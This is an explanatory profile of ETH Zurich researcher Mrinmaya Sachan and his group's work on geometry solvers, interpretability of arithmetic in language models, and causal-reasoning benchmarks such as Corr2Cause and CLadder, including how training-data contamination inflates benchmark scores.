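# Mrinmaya Sachan: career and research in natural language processing

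## Who is Mrinmaya Sachan, and how did he get from Carnegie Mellon to ETH Zurich?

Mrinmaya Sachan is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Science, the rank given in *Mrinmaya Sachan*, a profile by the funder Schmidt Sciences. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, and leads the Language, Reasoning and Education (LRE) Lab.

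Most of the lab's recent work is about language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions and hold conversations. The lab studies how these programs handle arithmetic and other reasoning, whether they can distinguish causation from correlation, how groups of them cooperate, and whether they can tutor well.

Nearly all of this is joint work. The *Mrinmaya Sachan* page on dblp, a public index of computer science papers, listed 114 conference papers and 134 preprints by late 2025, though many of the preprints are earlier versions of the conference papers. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the head of the group is usually listed last or near the end. Sachan's name is mostly listed there, so a finding from one of these papers is the team's, not simply his personal opinion.

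### Kanpur, Pittsburgh, Zurich

Sachan earned a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering and an Academic Excellence Award at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, according to the biography for his 2019 talk *Towards Literate Artificial Intelligence*. He then did his doctorate in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

His adviser there was Eric Xing, who has doctorates in molecular biology and computer science. Xing's group worked on language, statistical genetics, and software for spreading machine learning over many computers. (Xing has since become president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.) Sachan also wrote with other senior people inside and outside the department. The CV of Xing (2022) lists a 2019 journal article, "Discourse in Multimedia", by Sachan, Avinava Dubey, Eduard Hovy, Dan Roth, Tom Mitchell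 and Xing. Hovy and Roth are well-known NLP researchers, and Mitchell is one of the founders of machine learning.

Sachan received his doctorate in 2019, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) and Xing's list of former students. In March of that year, while still a doctoral candidate, he was presenting his thesis to possible employers and colleagues. He spoke at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken on 5 March and gave the same talk at Georgia Tech as a candidate for a faculty job (*CSE Faculty Candidate Seminar*, 2019). He had moved to Zurich by July 2022, when Xing listed him as an assistant professor at ETH.

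Biographies of Sachan disagree about two of his honours, one of which is a Facebook fellowship. Both 2019 talk announcements describe him as a finalist for it, as does RegHorizon's *Sachan Mrinmaya*, which dates from his time at ETH. The biographies at Schmidt Sciences and at Rycolab, a neighbouring research group in Zurich, credit him with "IBM and Facebook fellowships". Finalist is the safer reading, because the 2019 version is closest to the event and the other looks like a shortened version of the same sentence. His IBM fellowship, Siebel scholarship and fellowship from Carnegie Mellon's Center for Machine Learning and Health are undisputed.

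The other disagreement concerns an award at the 2015 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference in NLP. Sachan's biographies list an outstanding paper award, while Xing's CV lists an honourable mention without naming the paper. These are probably two names for the same award, and neither is the top prize.

### School examinations as a test of machines

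The thesis, also called *Towards Literate Artificial Intelligence*, starts from an argument Sachan made in the talk. He said that AI had made striking progress over the previous decade, but that its systems still lacked abilities essential to human intelligence. They could not really understand language, had no common-sense knowledge about the world, and could not draw inferences. To determine whether a system had these abilities, he proposed evaluating it with standardized tests, as schools do with children.

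Sachan was recommending school tests as a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In October 2018 he and three co-authors gave a tutorial on the subject at an NLP conference in Melbourne. *Standardized Tests as benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence* (Sachan, Seo and colleagues, 2018) presented school tests as a replacement for the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's.

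In their slides, Sachan and colleagues listed easy access and easy measurement among the reasons for using exams to test machines. An exam produces a mark, whereas the Turing test depends on a judge's impression, and a machine can do well at it by being evasive or charming. Exams also allow machines to be compared with people, since many students have already sat the same papers.

The idea was not new with Sachan, and the tutorial slides credit it to earlier proposals by Ronald Brachman, Hector Levesque and Peter Clark. What the tutorial added was a way to sort the tests:

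- **Open-domain tests** include reading comprehension and elementary school science. The system has to find support for an answer somewhere in the material that students study.
- **Closed-domain tests** include algebra, geometry and Newtonian physics at an intermediate level. Here finding a passage is no help. The system needs the theorems or laws of the subject, and it has to reason with them.

Both systems in Sachan's thesis were tested on closed-domain exams. Closed domains are convenient for programmers because they often rest on formal logic. A programmer can write down the axioms of school geometry, but not everything a child needs to know to follow a story.

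Other people who worked on exams at the time were careful about how much a good mark proves. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams (2019)* describes Aristo, a system that went from failing to excellent marks on school science tests. According to the paper, a good benchmark should cover a variety of abilities and be measurable, understandable, accessible, motivating and hard to game. Standardized tests meet many of these requirements, but they are "not a full test of machine intelligence".

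That qualification matters more for the closed-domain tests than for the others. Examiners write for teenagers and take for granted everything a teenager can already do. A student who solves forty geometry problems can also read a bus timetable and explain a joke, but a program that solves them may be able to do nothing else, so the same mark supports a much weaker conclusion about the program. Geometry also requires very little common sense, the second ability on Sachan's list, because the background knowledge it needs fits in a short list of theorems. Physics requires somewhat more. To solve a problem about a dropped ball, the solver has to know that the ball starts at rest, which may be missing from the question.

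### From a question to a program

In his thesis, Sachan recommended exams and also built systems to take them, using a framework called Parsing to Programs, or P2P. Sachan and Xing (2018) presented P2P as a framework for "situated" question answering in *Parsing to Programs*, at a data mining conference in London that August.

Krishnamurthy, Tafjord and Kembhavi (2016), in *Semantic Parsing to Probabilistic Programs for Situated Question Answering*, explain the term. Situated question answering means answering questions about an environment such as an image or a diagram. The solver has to interpret the question and the picture together, and use background knowledge to choose the answer. Their own system, from the Allen Institute for AI, came two years before P2P and has a very similar name, because it joins the same two techniques:

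- **Semantic parsing** turns a sentence into an expression in a formal language that a computer can work with.
- **Probabilistic programming** means writing programs in which some quantities are uncertain, and leaving the computer to work out which values are likely.

An invented question of the kind that appears on school exams shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that a triangle ABC comes with this text:

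> In the figure, angle ABC is a right angle, AB is 6 and BC is 8. D is the midpoint of AC. How long is BD?

**Step 1: read the text.** The semantic parser turns each statement into a formal one, and marks what the question wants.

- RightAngle(A, B, C)
- Length(AB) = 6
- Length(BC) = 8
- Midpoint(D, AC) *or* Midpoint(D, BD)
- Find: Length(BD)

The fourth line has two candidates because "its midpoint" is ambiguous. Grammatically, D could be the midpoint of AC or of the segment from B. A human reader hardly notices this, but a parser has to keep both readings, with a probability for each.

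The second step is to read the diagram. D lies between A and C, and the segment from B ends at D. A point at the end of a segment cannot be its midpoint, so the probability of Midpoint(D, BD) drops to about zero, leaving Midpoint(D, AC). The text and the diagram must be interpreted together because the text alone does not settle what the question means.

**Step 3: The solver applies the rules of the subject.** These are theorems in the form of if-then rules, and two of them are relevant here.

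- *Pythagoras.* If RightAngle(X, Y, Z), then XZ² = XY² + YZ².
- *Median to the hypotenuse.* If RightAngle(X, Y, Z) and Midpoint(M, XZ), then YM = XZ / 2.

The first rule gives AC² = 36 + 64 = 100, so AC = 10. With AC known, the second rule gives BD = 10 / 2 = 5.

**Step 4: answer.** The solver returns 5, or picks the option that matches 5 if the question is multiple choice.

The arithmetic in step 3 is trivial for a computer, but if the system gets step 1 or step 2 wrong, the second rule never applies and correct arithmetic can't fix the answer. Most of the difficulty is in the reading, so this is a problem in NLP as well as automated geometry.

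The same approach also works for physics, but with different rules. For a block sliding down a slope, the text might give the mass and the diagram might give the angle. The rules would relate force, mass and acceleration, rather than sides and angles as in geometry.

Somebody has to supply the theorems. A programmer could type them in, but Sachan, Dubey and Xing showed in 2017 that a system can collect them from mathematics textbooks. Their method relies on context and typography, since textbooks tend to set a theorem apart on the page. It also takes advantage of the fact that textbooks repeat each other. Several books will state Pythagoras's theorem in different words, and they introduce their theorems in a broadly similar order, so each book helps to confirm what the method finds in the others. The system then converts each theorem into a Horn clause, which is a rule with any number of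 conditions and a single conclusion:

*p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ → q*

Both rules in step 3 have this form. Adding the harvested rules improved on the best existing results in solving geometry problems.

A second difficulty is knowing which theorem to use. The example needs two, but a real solver has many more available, and most of those that apply at a given step don't help solve the problem. In *Learning to Solve Geometry Problems from Natural Language Demonstrations in Textbooks*, Sachan and Xing (2017) took inspiration from humans' and animals' skill at imitation. They gave the system worked textbook solutions, written in ordinary language, as demonstrations to learn from. These solutions show which theorems a competent person used and in what order, which a list of theorems leaves out.

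In the 2019 talks, Sachan reported that P2P did at least as well as the average student on textbook questions, geometry questions from past papers of the SAT (an American college admission test), and mechanics questions from Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of university-level courses in secondary school. These results were good for the time. The average student is a modest standard and the two subjects are narrow, but the systems had to get from English sentences and a drawing to a correct answer.

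AI has since advanced well beyond school examinations into research mathematics, and general-purpose language models do this without a hand-built solver for each subject.

### The lab in Zurich

The LRE lab is part of ETH's Institute for Machine Learning, within the computer science department. According to its website, the lab also belongs to ELLIS (a European network of machine learning researchers), ETH's AI Center, the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, and a doctoral programme in the learning sciences that ETH runs jointly with EPFL, its sister institute in Lausanne. Its funding comes from the Swiss National Science Foundation, ETH research grants, the Hasler foundation, the AI Center and the Max Planck ETH Center.

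The lab names three areas of focus: reasoning in natural language, processing long documents, and NLP for education. The reasoning work particularly covers causality and "neuro-symbolic" approaches, which combine neural networks with explicit rules like those in the geometry example. The education work nearly reverses Sachan's thesis research at Carnegie Mellon, in which he and his co-authors used school textbooks to teach a machine. According to the lab's description in a 2026 conference programme from All Academic, one of its core aims is to redesign tutoring software around language models.

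Several of the lab's doctoral researchers also have an adviser or affiliation outside it. Mačina, who works on language models as tutors, is advised by both Sachan and Manu Kapur. He is also a fellow of the ETH AI Center, according to Zeller's profile of him, *Smarter learning with AI* (2025). Junling Wang, another doctoral fellow of the AI Center, belongs to both Sachan's lab and April Wang's lab on programming education and human-computer interaction, according to Junling Wang's *About Me*. Sankalan Pal Chowdhury came to research on tutoring through a master's thesis on collecting tutoring conversations. Pal Chowdhury names Nico Daheim and Sachan as its supervisors, and in 2023 it won the Fritz Kutter prize for the best practice-oriented master's thesis in Switzerland. Three other members of the lab, Kumar Shridhar, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and Yilmazcan Özyurt, passed their doctoral defences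 in the summer of 2025.

Sachan's most important outside connection is with Bernhard Schölkopf, a leading researcher on causality in machine learning at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany. The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems links the institute with ETH and supports doctoral students who work across the two. According to the institute, the center supported the doctorate of Andreas Opedal, who studies how language models do arithmetic, and his three advisers were Sachan, Schölkopf and Ryan Cotterell, who runs Rycolab.

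Schölkopf is also a frequent co-author. He co-wrote eight of the 25 conference papers that dblp lists for Sachan in 2024. Seven of those eight were also co-written by Zhijing Jin, who received a joint doctorate from the Max Planck institute and ETH in 2024. Jin became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto in July 2025, according to the university's *New faculty spotlight*. Much of the work with Jin and Schölkopf concerns causality, where the basic tool is the intervention, which means deliberately changing one variable while holding the others fixed to see what it causes.

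Alessandro Stolfo was first author of a 2023 paper with Jin, Shridhar, Schölkopf and Sachan that applied causal methods to mathematical reasoning. He has since worked on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Vilém Zouhar has written with Sachan on machine translation and on how language models split text into pieces. Stolfo, Zouhar and Jin are all close collaborators of Sachan's, but their shared papers do not establish whether he formally supervised them.

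Sachan and Jin also have a joint grant from Schmidt Sciences, under a programme on the science of trustworthy AI, for a project that returns to the problem that opened his thesis. They plan to use mechanistic interpretability to find out whether a language model's benchmark score comes from real ability or from memorising the test questions. The score alone can't show this, because the model may have been trained on the questions and their answers. This was hardly a concern with Parsing to Programs, because anyone could follow its steps from the question through the theorems to the answer.

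## What has his group learned about how language models reason?

A language model turns a question into an answer through billions of multiplications. Training, rather than a programmer, determined what each of them does, so the model contains no list of theorems that researchers could read. Sachan and his co-authors have studied this process by altering questions and watching how the answers change, and by altering the network's activity while it computes an answer.

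### Altering the question

The group first studied models from the outside. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses word problems such as "Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more. How many will he have?" Only the numbers and the operation matter to the answer, so a model that reasons properly should react to changes that affect the answer and ignore those that don't.

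- Replace 12 and 13 with 10 and 15. The answer is still 25, and the model should still give it.
- Replace them with 20 and 15. The answer is now 35, and the model should follow.
- Keep 12 and 13, but tell a different story that also calls for addition. Again the answer should stay at 25.

The team counted how often a model's answer changed in each case. When edits to the numbers or wording keep the correct answer the same, the count gives their *direct causal effect*, which should be close to zero unless the model is brittle. When the correct answer is allowed to change, the count gives the *total causal effect*, which should be high, and a low value means the model is unresponsive.

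They tested 13 GPT models, from a cut-down GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the smaller models changed their answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Davinci-003 did much better on problems with two numbers, where it wrongly changed its answer 17% of the time, but on problems with three numbers it did so 87% of the time.

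OpenAI's interface limited how precisely the team could measure the GPT-3 models, and the problems may have been in any of the models' training data. The percentages describe only models from 2022 and earlier. The test works on any model that answers questions, but it can only show that an answer changed for no good reason, not what inside the model caused the change.

### From the numbers to the answer

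In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied the internal workings of language models doing arithmetic. (Yonatan Belinkov is an interpretability researcher at the Technion in Israel.) They described their paper as the first, to their knowledge, to connect mechanistic interpretability with the mathematical abilities of such models.

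Some background is needed on how the models work. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. GPT-J, the main model in the study, has 28 layers. Each layer has two components:

- **Attention** moves information between tokens. In "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", it lets the end of the question take in something about the 25 and the 7.
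- **The feed-forward layer**, also called an MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time and transforms the information already there.

Each component adds its output to the hidden state:

*new state = old state + attention output + MLP output*

The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state, so whatever it computes about 25 and 7 has to reach that position by the final layer.

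To find the components that do the work, the team used causal mediation analysis. This treats each component as a possible link in the chain between a cause, here the numbers in the question, and an effect, here the answer. Other researchers had already used it to study gender bias and factual memory in language models. For arithmetic, it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and save the output of every component. Call the correct answer *r*, so *r* = 32.
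2. Run it on "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", where the correct answer is *r′* = 18. Record the probabilities that the model gives to 32 and to 18.
3. Run the second question again, but overwrite the output of one component, at one token, with the output saved from the first question. Later layers then carry on from the altered state.
4. Record the two probabilities again. If the component carries information that matters, 32 should gain and 18 should lose.

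The size of the shift is the component's *indirect effect*. With P for the probabilities before the overwriting and P* for those after it, the formula is:

*IE = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]*

A component that makes no difference has an indirect effect of 0. As a hypothetical example, suppose the overwriting raises the probability of 32 from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers the probability of 18 from 0.60 to 0.40. The first term is 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 and the second is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so the indirect effect is 1.

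The formula measures relative change, so a small increase in a tiny probability can produce a large score. The researchers checked for this by repeating the analysis with differences in log probability, and the same components stood out.

They asked about all four operations, in six phrasings each, and put two solved examples before every question. Besides GPT-J, they tested Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training in arithmetic. In GPT-J the route from numbers to answer had three stages:

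1. The first MLP processes the numbers where they stand in the question.
2. Attention, mainly in layers 11 to 18, carries information about them to the last token.
3. MLPs around layers 19 and 20 process it there and add information about the result.

The operation itself, such as "sum" or "product", followed a parallel route.

The evidence for the third stage comes from a control experiment that tested whether late MLPs matter because they hold the result or only because they still pass along the original numbers. The team chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a component from one question to the other should disturb the model if the component holds the numbers, but should do little if it holds the result, which is 32 for both questions.

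The table shows what share of the MLPs' total effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from those in the later half of the network at the last token.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Late MLPs' share, results differ | Late MLPs' share, same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 67.8% | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 59.9% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 97.2% | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | 85.6% | 33.5% | 7.4% |

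The share falls sharply in all four models, as one would expect if these MLPs hold the result. The accuracies in the table aren't comparable across models, because the team gave LLaMA and Goat, which split numbers into digits, only questions with single-digit answers.

The late MLPs don't seem to handle every answer that is a number. The group gave GPT-J questions that only required finding a number in the text, such as how many of one item Paul has when the question has just stated it, and the late MLPs' share was 8.7%. For factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, their share was 4.2%, and the early MLPs at the subject's name accounted for most of the effect.

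They also ranked the individual neurons in layer 19 and compared the top 400 for each task. Sums in digits and sums in words shared half of these neurons, while sums and factual questions shared 9% to 10%, about as many as expected by chance.

### Does finding the place explain the method?

This evidence shows where GPT-J adds, but not how. Two programs could both reach the answer 32 by layer 20, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up a table, and causal mediation at the level of whole layers can't distinguish them. The 2023 paper makes a claim about the route that information takes, and it treats each attention module as a single block. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the route but disagree about the algorithm.

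The strongest confirmation comes from *All for One* (2025), in which Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues removed as much of the route as they could. In Llama-3-8B, they prevented tokens from exchanging information for the first 15 layers, nearly half the network. They then let the last token receive information from the others for just two layers and blocked this exchange in the remaining layers. On sums of three numbers, this stripped-down model still got 99.5% of the answers that the intact model got right. The transfer can therefore be much briefer than the 2023 results suggested, and the model doesn't seem to add the first two numbers partway through the question and save the subtotal. The figure was lower for multiplication, at 71%, and only 31% for sums of the form A − B + C.

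There are two main accounts of how language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which Belinkov also co-wrote, argues that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Many neurons each recognise a simple pattern and make answers that fit it more likely. One neuron in layer 30, for example, favours the tokens "5", "05" and "005". For 25 + 7, one neuron might favour answers in the thirties and another might favour answers ending in 2. Together they would favour 32, though neither does the addition.

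Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models add in a more orderly way. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with positions on several circular dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the models add by turning these dials, a method they call the Clock algorithm. To add 7 to 25, for example, the dial that repeats every 10 starts at 5 and moves forward 7 steps to 2, the last digit of 32.

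Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLPs 14 to 18 of GPT-J build the sum, and that MLPs 19 to 27 mostly translate it into an answer token. On this view, layers 19 and 20 stood out in the 2023 result because the sum becomes visible in the output there, after most of the addition is done. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that step. They also warn that the Clock may be only one of several methods that models use.

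The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 2 can be described either as a heuristic or as a position on the dial of 10.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the 2023 formula for the indirect effect to single neurons in three Llama-3 models. They posed the same calculation as bare symbols, Python code and a word problem, and found a small set of neurons that matters in all three. The 2023 study had left out word problems.

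They then took cases in which a model succeeded in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failing one. This fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons fixed almost none. The researchers conclude that a model fails on an unfamiliar wording because the usual neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different ones. If so, this would help explain the brittleness that Stolfo, Jin and colleagues measured without looking inside the models. But the copied activity comes from a run that got the right answer on the same numbers, so it probably contains that answer. The repair shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in any format, but it is weaker evidence of why the failing run didn't produce the right answer.

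It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current models. Most of the models in these experiments have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the sums were generally small enough for the answer to be a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models which split numbers into digits must need extra steps to combine them, and that models may learn different algorithms at different scales. The best sign that some findings carry over is a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to Naganna and colleagues' summary, it found separate pathways for rough size and exact digits, which resembles both accounts. Current models can also write out long calculations or run code, and mental arithmetic is only a small part of what they do in those cases.

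### Catching an error from the inside

If a model's internal activity contains the result before the model prints it, that activity might also reveal a mistake. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. They used probes, small programs trained to extract one piece of information from a network's hidden states. Each probe was trained to predict the first digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer.

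In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the digit the model would print about 92% of the time. Other probes, trained to predict the *correct* digit, also scored above 90%, even though the 800 sums were balanced so that the model got half of them wrong. One of the simplest probes reads the digit as an angle on a circle, like a dial marked 0 to 9, and did about as well as much larger ones.

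A probe could in principle get the correct digit by doing the addition itself. The authors argue against this because probes could already read both original numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit, but could not predict the sum until much later layers. They think the model is more likely to hold partial, noisy information about the result in its hidden state than to "know" the right answer, and that the probe extracts this information better than the model's own output stage does.

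The team could tell when the model was about to make a mistake, either by comparing the two predictions or by training a single probe on right and wrong answers. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Without further training, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on word problems that the model solved in written steps.

Correcting the errors was much harder than detecting them. Among 685 steps from word problems, the best detector flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were right. For each flagged step, the team added a prompt such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The best wording fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. A more forceful wording fixed fewer and made one of the correct steps wrong. The method therefore detects errors fairly well but corrects few of them,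 at least in a model this small. The main experiments cover only addition, with every step written as an equation.

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but the model may never use it. Causal mediation, which overwrites a component, shows that the model does use the information there.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), with Stolfo as first author, examines how a model adjusts its certainty. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. They increase the size of the hidden state in directions that the output stage nearly ignores. The model then rescales the whole state to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between candidate words' scores and makes the prediction less confident. Other neurons push predictions towards or away from common words.

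*Competition of Mechanisms*, by Francesco Ortu, Jin and colleagues, including Sachan and Schölkopf, examines what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, for example by stating that Google developed the iPhone. The model can either recall the fact or copy the false statement. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a small number of attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention module) strongly influenced which it did, and the team could make the models recall the fact more often by adjusting a few of these heads. Both papers studied models with at most about seven billion parameters, so it is again unclear whether the findings hold for larger models.

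### Problems that no model has seen

Single sums are a poor test of long chains of reasoning, and published word problems may be in a model's training data. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties by generating new problems from a specification of their proofs.

A proof here is a tree. The facts in the problem are the leaves, each reasoning step joins some of them into a new fact, and the answer is the root. Take this invented example:

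> Ana has 5 apples. Ben has 3 more than Ana. Cara has 4 apples. Dan has 2 more than Cara. How many do Ben and Dan have together?

The solver has to work out that Ben has 8 and Dan has 6 before adding them to get 14. Opedal and colleagues call such a proof nonlinear, because a step combines two derived facts. In a linear proof, each step adds one stated fact to the running result, as when Ben has more than Ana and Cara has more than Ben. The program can make either kind as deep or as wide as the experimenter likes, and it writes the correct solution along with the problem. The experimenter can then show a model simple solved examples and test it on much harder problems.

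Most models got worse as the proofs became deeper and wider. Nonlinear proofs were the hardest, and even GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, struggled with them. The order of the sentences also affected the results, although it makes no difference to the logic. Giving the models solved examples as hard as the test problems did not always help. A varied set of easier examples, or no examples, sometimes worked as well or better.

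The team also tested two early reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. On a set of complex problems with the sentences shuffled, OpenAI's o1 solved 5% and DeepSeek's R1 solved 11%. Those scores depended heavily on how much text the models were allowed to produce, so they partly measure that allowance. They are also well out of date and don't show the limit of what language models can do. MathGAP itself should stay useful for longer, because the team can always generate a harder set of problems that no model can have memorised.

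That doesn't help with the many benchmarks whose questions are already public. Sachan and Jin's project on memorisation, funded by Schmidt Sciences, targets these benchmarks, but the funder's description gives no findings. The 2023 study is somewhat encouraging because recalling a fact and working out a sum left clearly different traces in GPT-J. The harder cases probably lie in between. For example, a neuron that promotes answers ending in 2 doesn't store the answer to 25 + 7, but it doesn't perform addition as taught in school either. If models get their answers from thousands of such neurons, Sachan and Jin will also have to decide how general a shortcut must be before it counts as ability.

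## What did the work with Zhijing Jin and Bernhard Schölkopf find about causality and cooperation?

In their papers together, Sachan, Jin and Schölkopf studied whether language models can work out what causes what. They also used economic games to study how groups of models behave when self-interest conflicts with the common good.

### When a correlation does not settle the cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, give the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance, which can rise together without either causing the other. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose that over 100 hot days and 100 cool days, an ice cream stand and a nearby pool are each busy on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cool ones, though not always on the same days.

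| | Pool busy when the stand is busy | Pool busy when the stand is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 68 of 100 (68%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Hot days | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Cool days | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

Over all days, a busy stand goes with a busy pool. Among hot days alone, or cool days alone, the stand makes no difference. Three causal graphs, in which arrows run from cause to effect, fit this pattern equally well:

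- stand ← weather → pool
- stand → weather → pool
- stand ← weather ← pool

People would pick the first from everyday experience, but the numbers give no reason to prefer it. If the names were replaced with the letters A, B and C, nobody could tell which to choose.

The team's test, Corr2Cause, uses letters for this reason. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent once others are held fixed. It then gives a causal relation, and the model has to judge whether it follows. A program finds the correct answer by collecting every graph that fits the statistics and marking the relation valid only if it holds in all of them. "The weather directly causes the pool to be busy" is invalid because it fails in the third graph.

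Correlations are sometimes enough to establish causation. Suppose that talent and effort each correlate with admission to a university, but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, the only causal structure that fits is talent → admission ← effort, so the conclusion "talent directly causes admission" is valid.

The full set has over 200,000 questions with two to six variables. Most proposed relations are invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time. The team therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid relations it finds. A perfect F1 is 100, and a model that always answers "invalid" gets 0.

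In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29.1 on the test, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. The best of the 17 models, at 33.4, was BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Extra training on the test's own questions raised one model to 94.7, but it had learned much more about their phrasing than about causes, so its score fell to 55.5 when the team reworded the proposed relations and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables.

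Those scores are now out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two reasoning models from early 2025. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6. Splitting the task into four prompts raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8. However, even the single prompt set out the steps of a standard algorithm for recovering causal graphs. The results therefore show that these models could follow the procedure fairly well, which is easier than devising it.

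The test is still in use, and *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends its graphs from a maximum size of six to 24. The paper's baseline for a model used on its own is still GPT-4, which scored 29.1, so that figure doesn't show how 2026 models perform.

### From the graph to the answer

CLadder, a second benchmark from 2023 by Jin, Sachan, Schölkopf and others, tests the opposite direction by giving the model the causal graph and some probabilities and asking a yes-or-no question. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a graph, a query, a program that computes the answer and a template that puts everything into English.

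The name comes from the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causality. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, illustrates its three rungs with students and coffee:

- **Seeing:** do students who drink more coffee get better marks?
- **Doing:** if someone makes students drink coffee before an exam, will their marks improve?
- **Imagining:** Bob drank coffee and got 85%. Would he have done worse without it?

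The ice cream example shows how the graph determines an answer on the second rung. Suppose the graph is stand ← weather → pool, and the question is whether making the stand busy, say by giving ice cream away, would fill the pool. This is an intervention, which Pearl writes as "do". The calculation takes the pool's figures for each kind of weather and weights them by how common that weather is:

*P(pool busy | do(stand busy)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5*

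The same sum for a quiet stand is also 0.5, so the correct answer is no. Comparing 68% with 32% would lead a model to the incorrect answer, yes.

GPT-4 originally answered 62% of the 10,112 questions correctly, while guessing would get about half right. With a prompt that led it through the steps of causal inference, it reached 70% overall but only 62% on the third rung. Replacing the variables with nonsense words made almost no difference.

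Models have improved greatly since then. Vamosi found that Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 84% alone and 89% after debating its answers with a version of DeepSeek-R1. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. GPT-5.5 answered 81% correctly when it replied at once and 95% when it reasoned first. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 93% with reasoning. In an earlier study that Vamosi cites, three trained graduate students also scored about 95%, on a sample of 100 questions.

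Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They found that the program leaves patterns in its questions. For example, in many questions about the effect of an intervention, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer correctly. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length, certain words and a few of the numbers. The classifier, which does no causal reasoning, got 87% of the questions right.

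The researchers also deleted text required for the calculation. Removing the background and the graph lowered the scores of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Removing the probabilities made the questions unanswerable, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns.

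This is good evidence that a high score on CLadder proves little by itself. It is weaker evidence that current models rely only on shortcuts, and some of the same study's results are evidence against this. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. On questions about "collider bias", like the university example, the correct answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not". The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got only 70%. A model that had learned the program's patterns should have found these questions the easiest.

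Clarke and colleagues also report that every commercial model they tried, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50% on CounterBench, a similar test by other researchers. Because the scores stayed flat across more than three years of progress, they may reflect the test, or the requirement to answer in one word, as much as the models' abilities.

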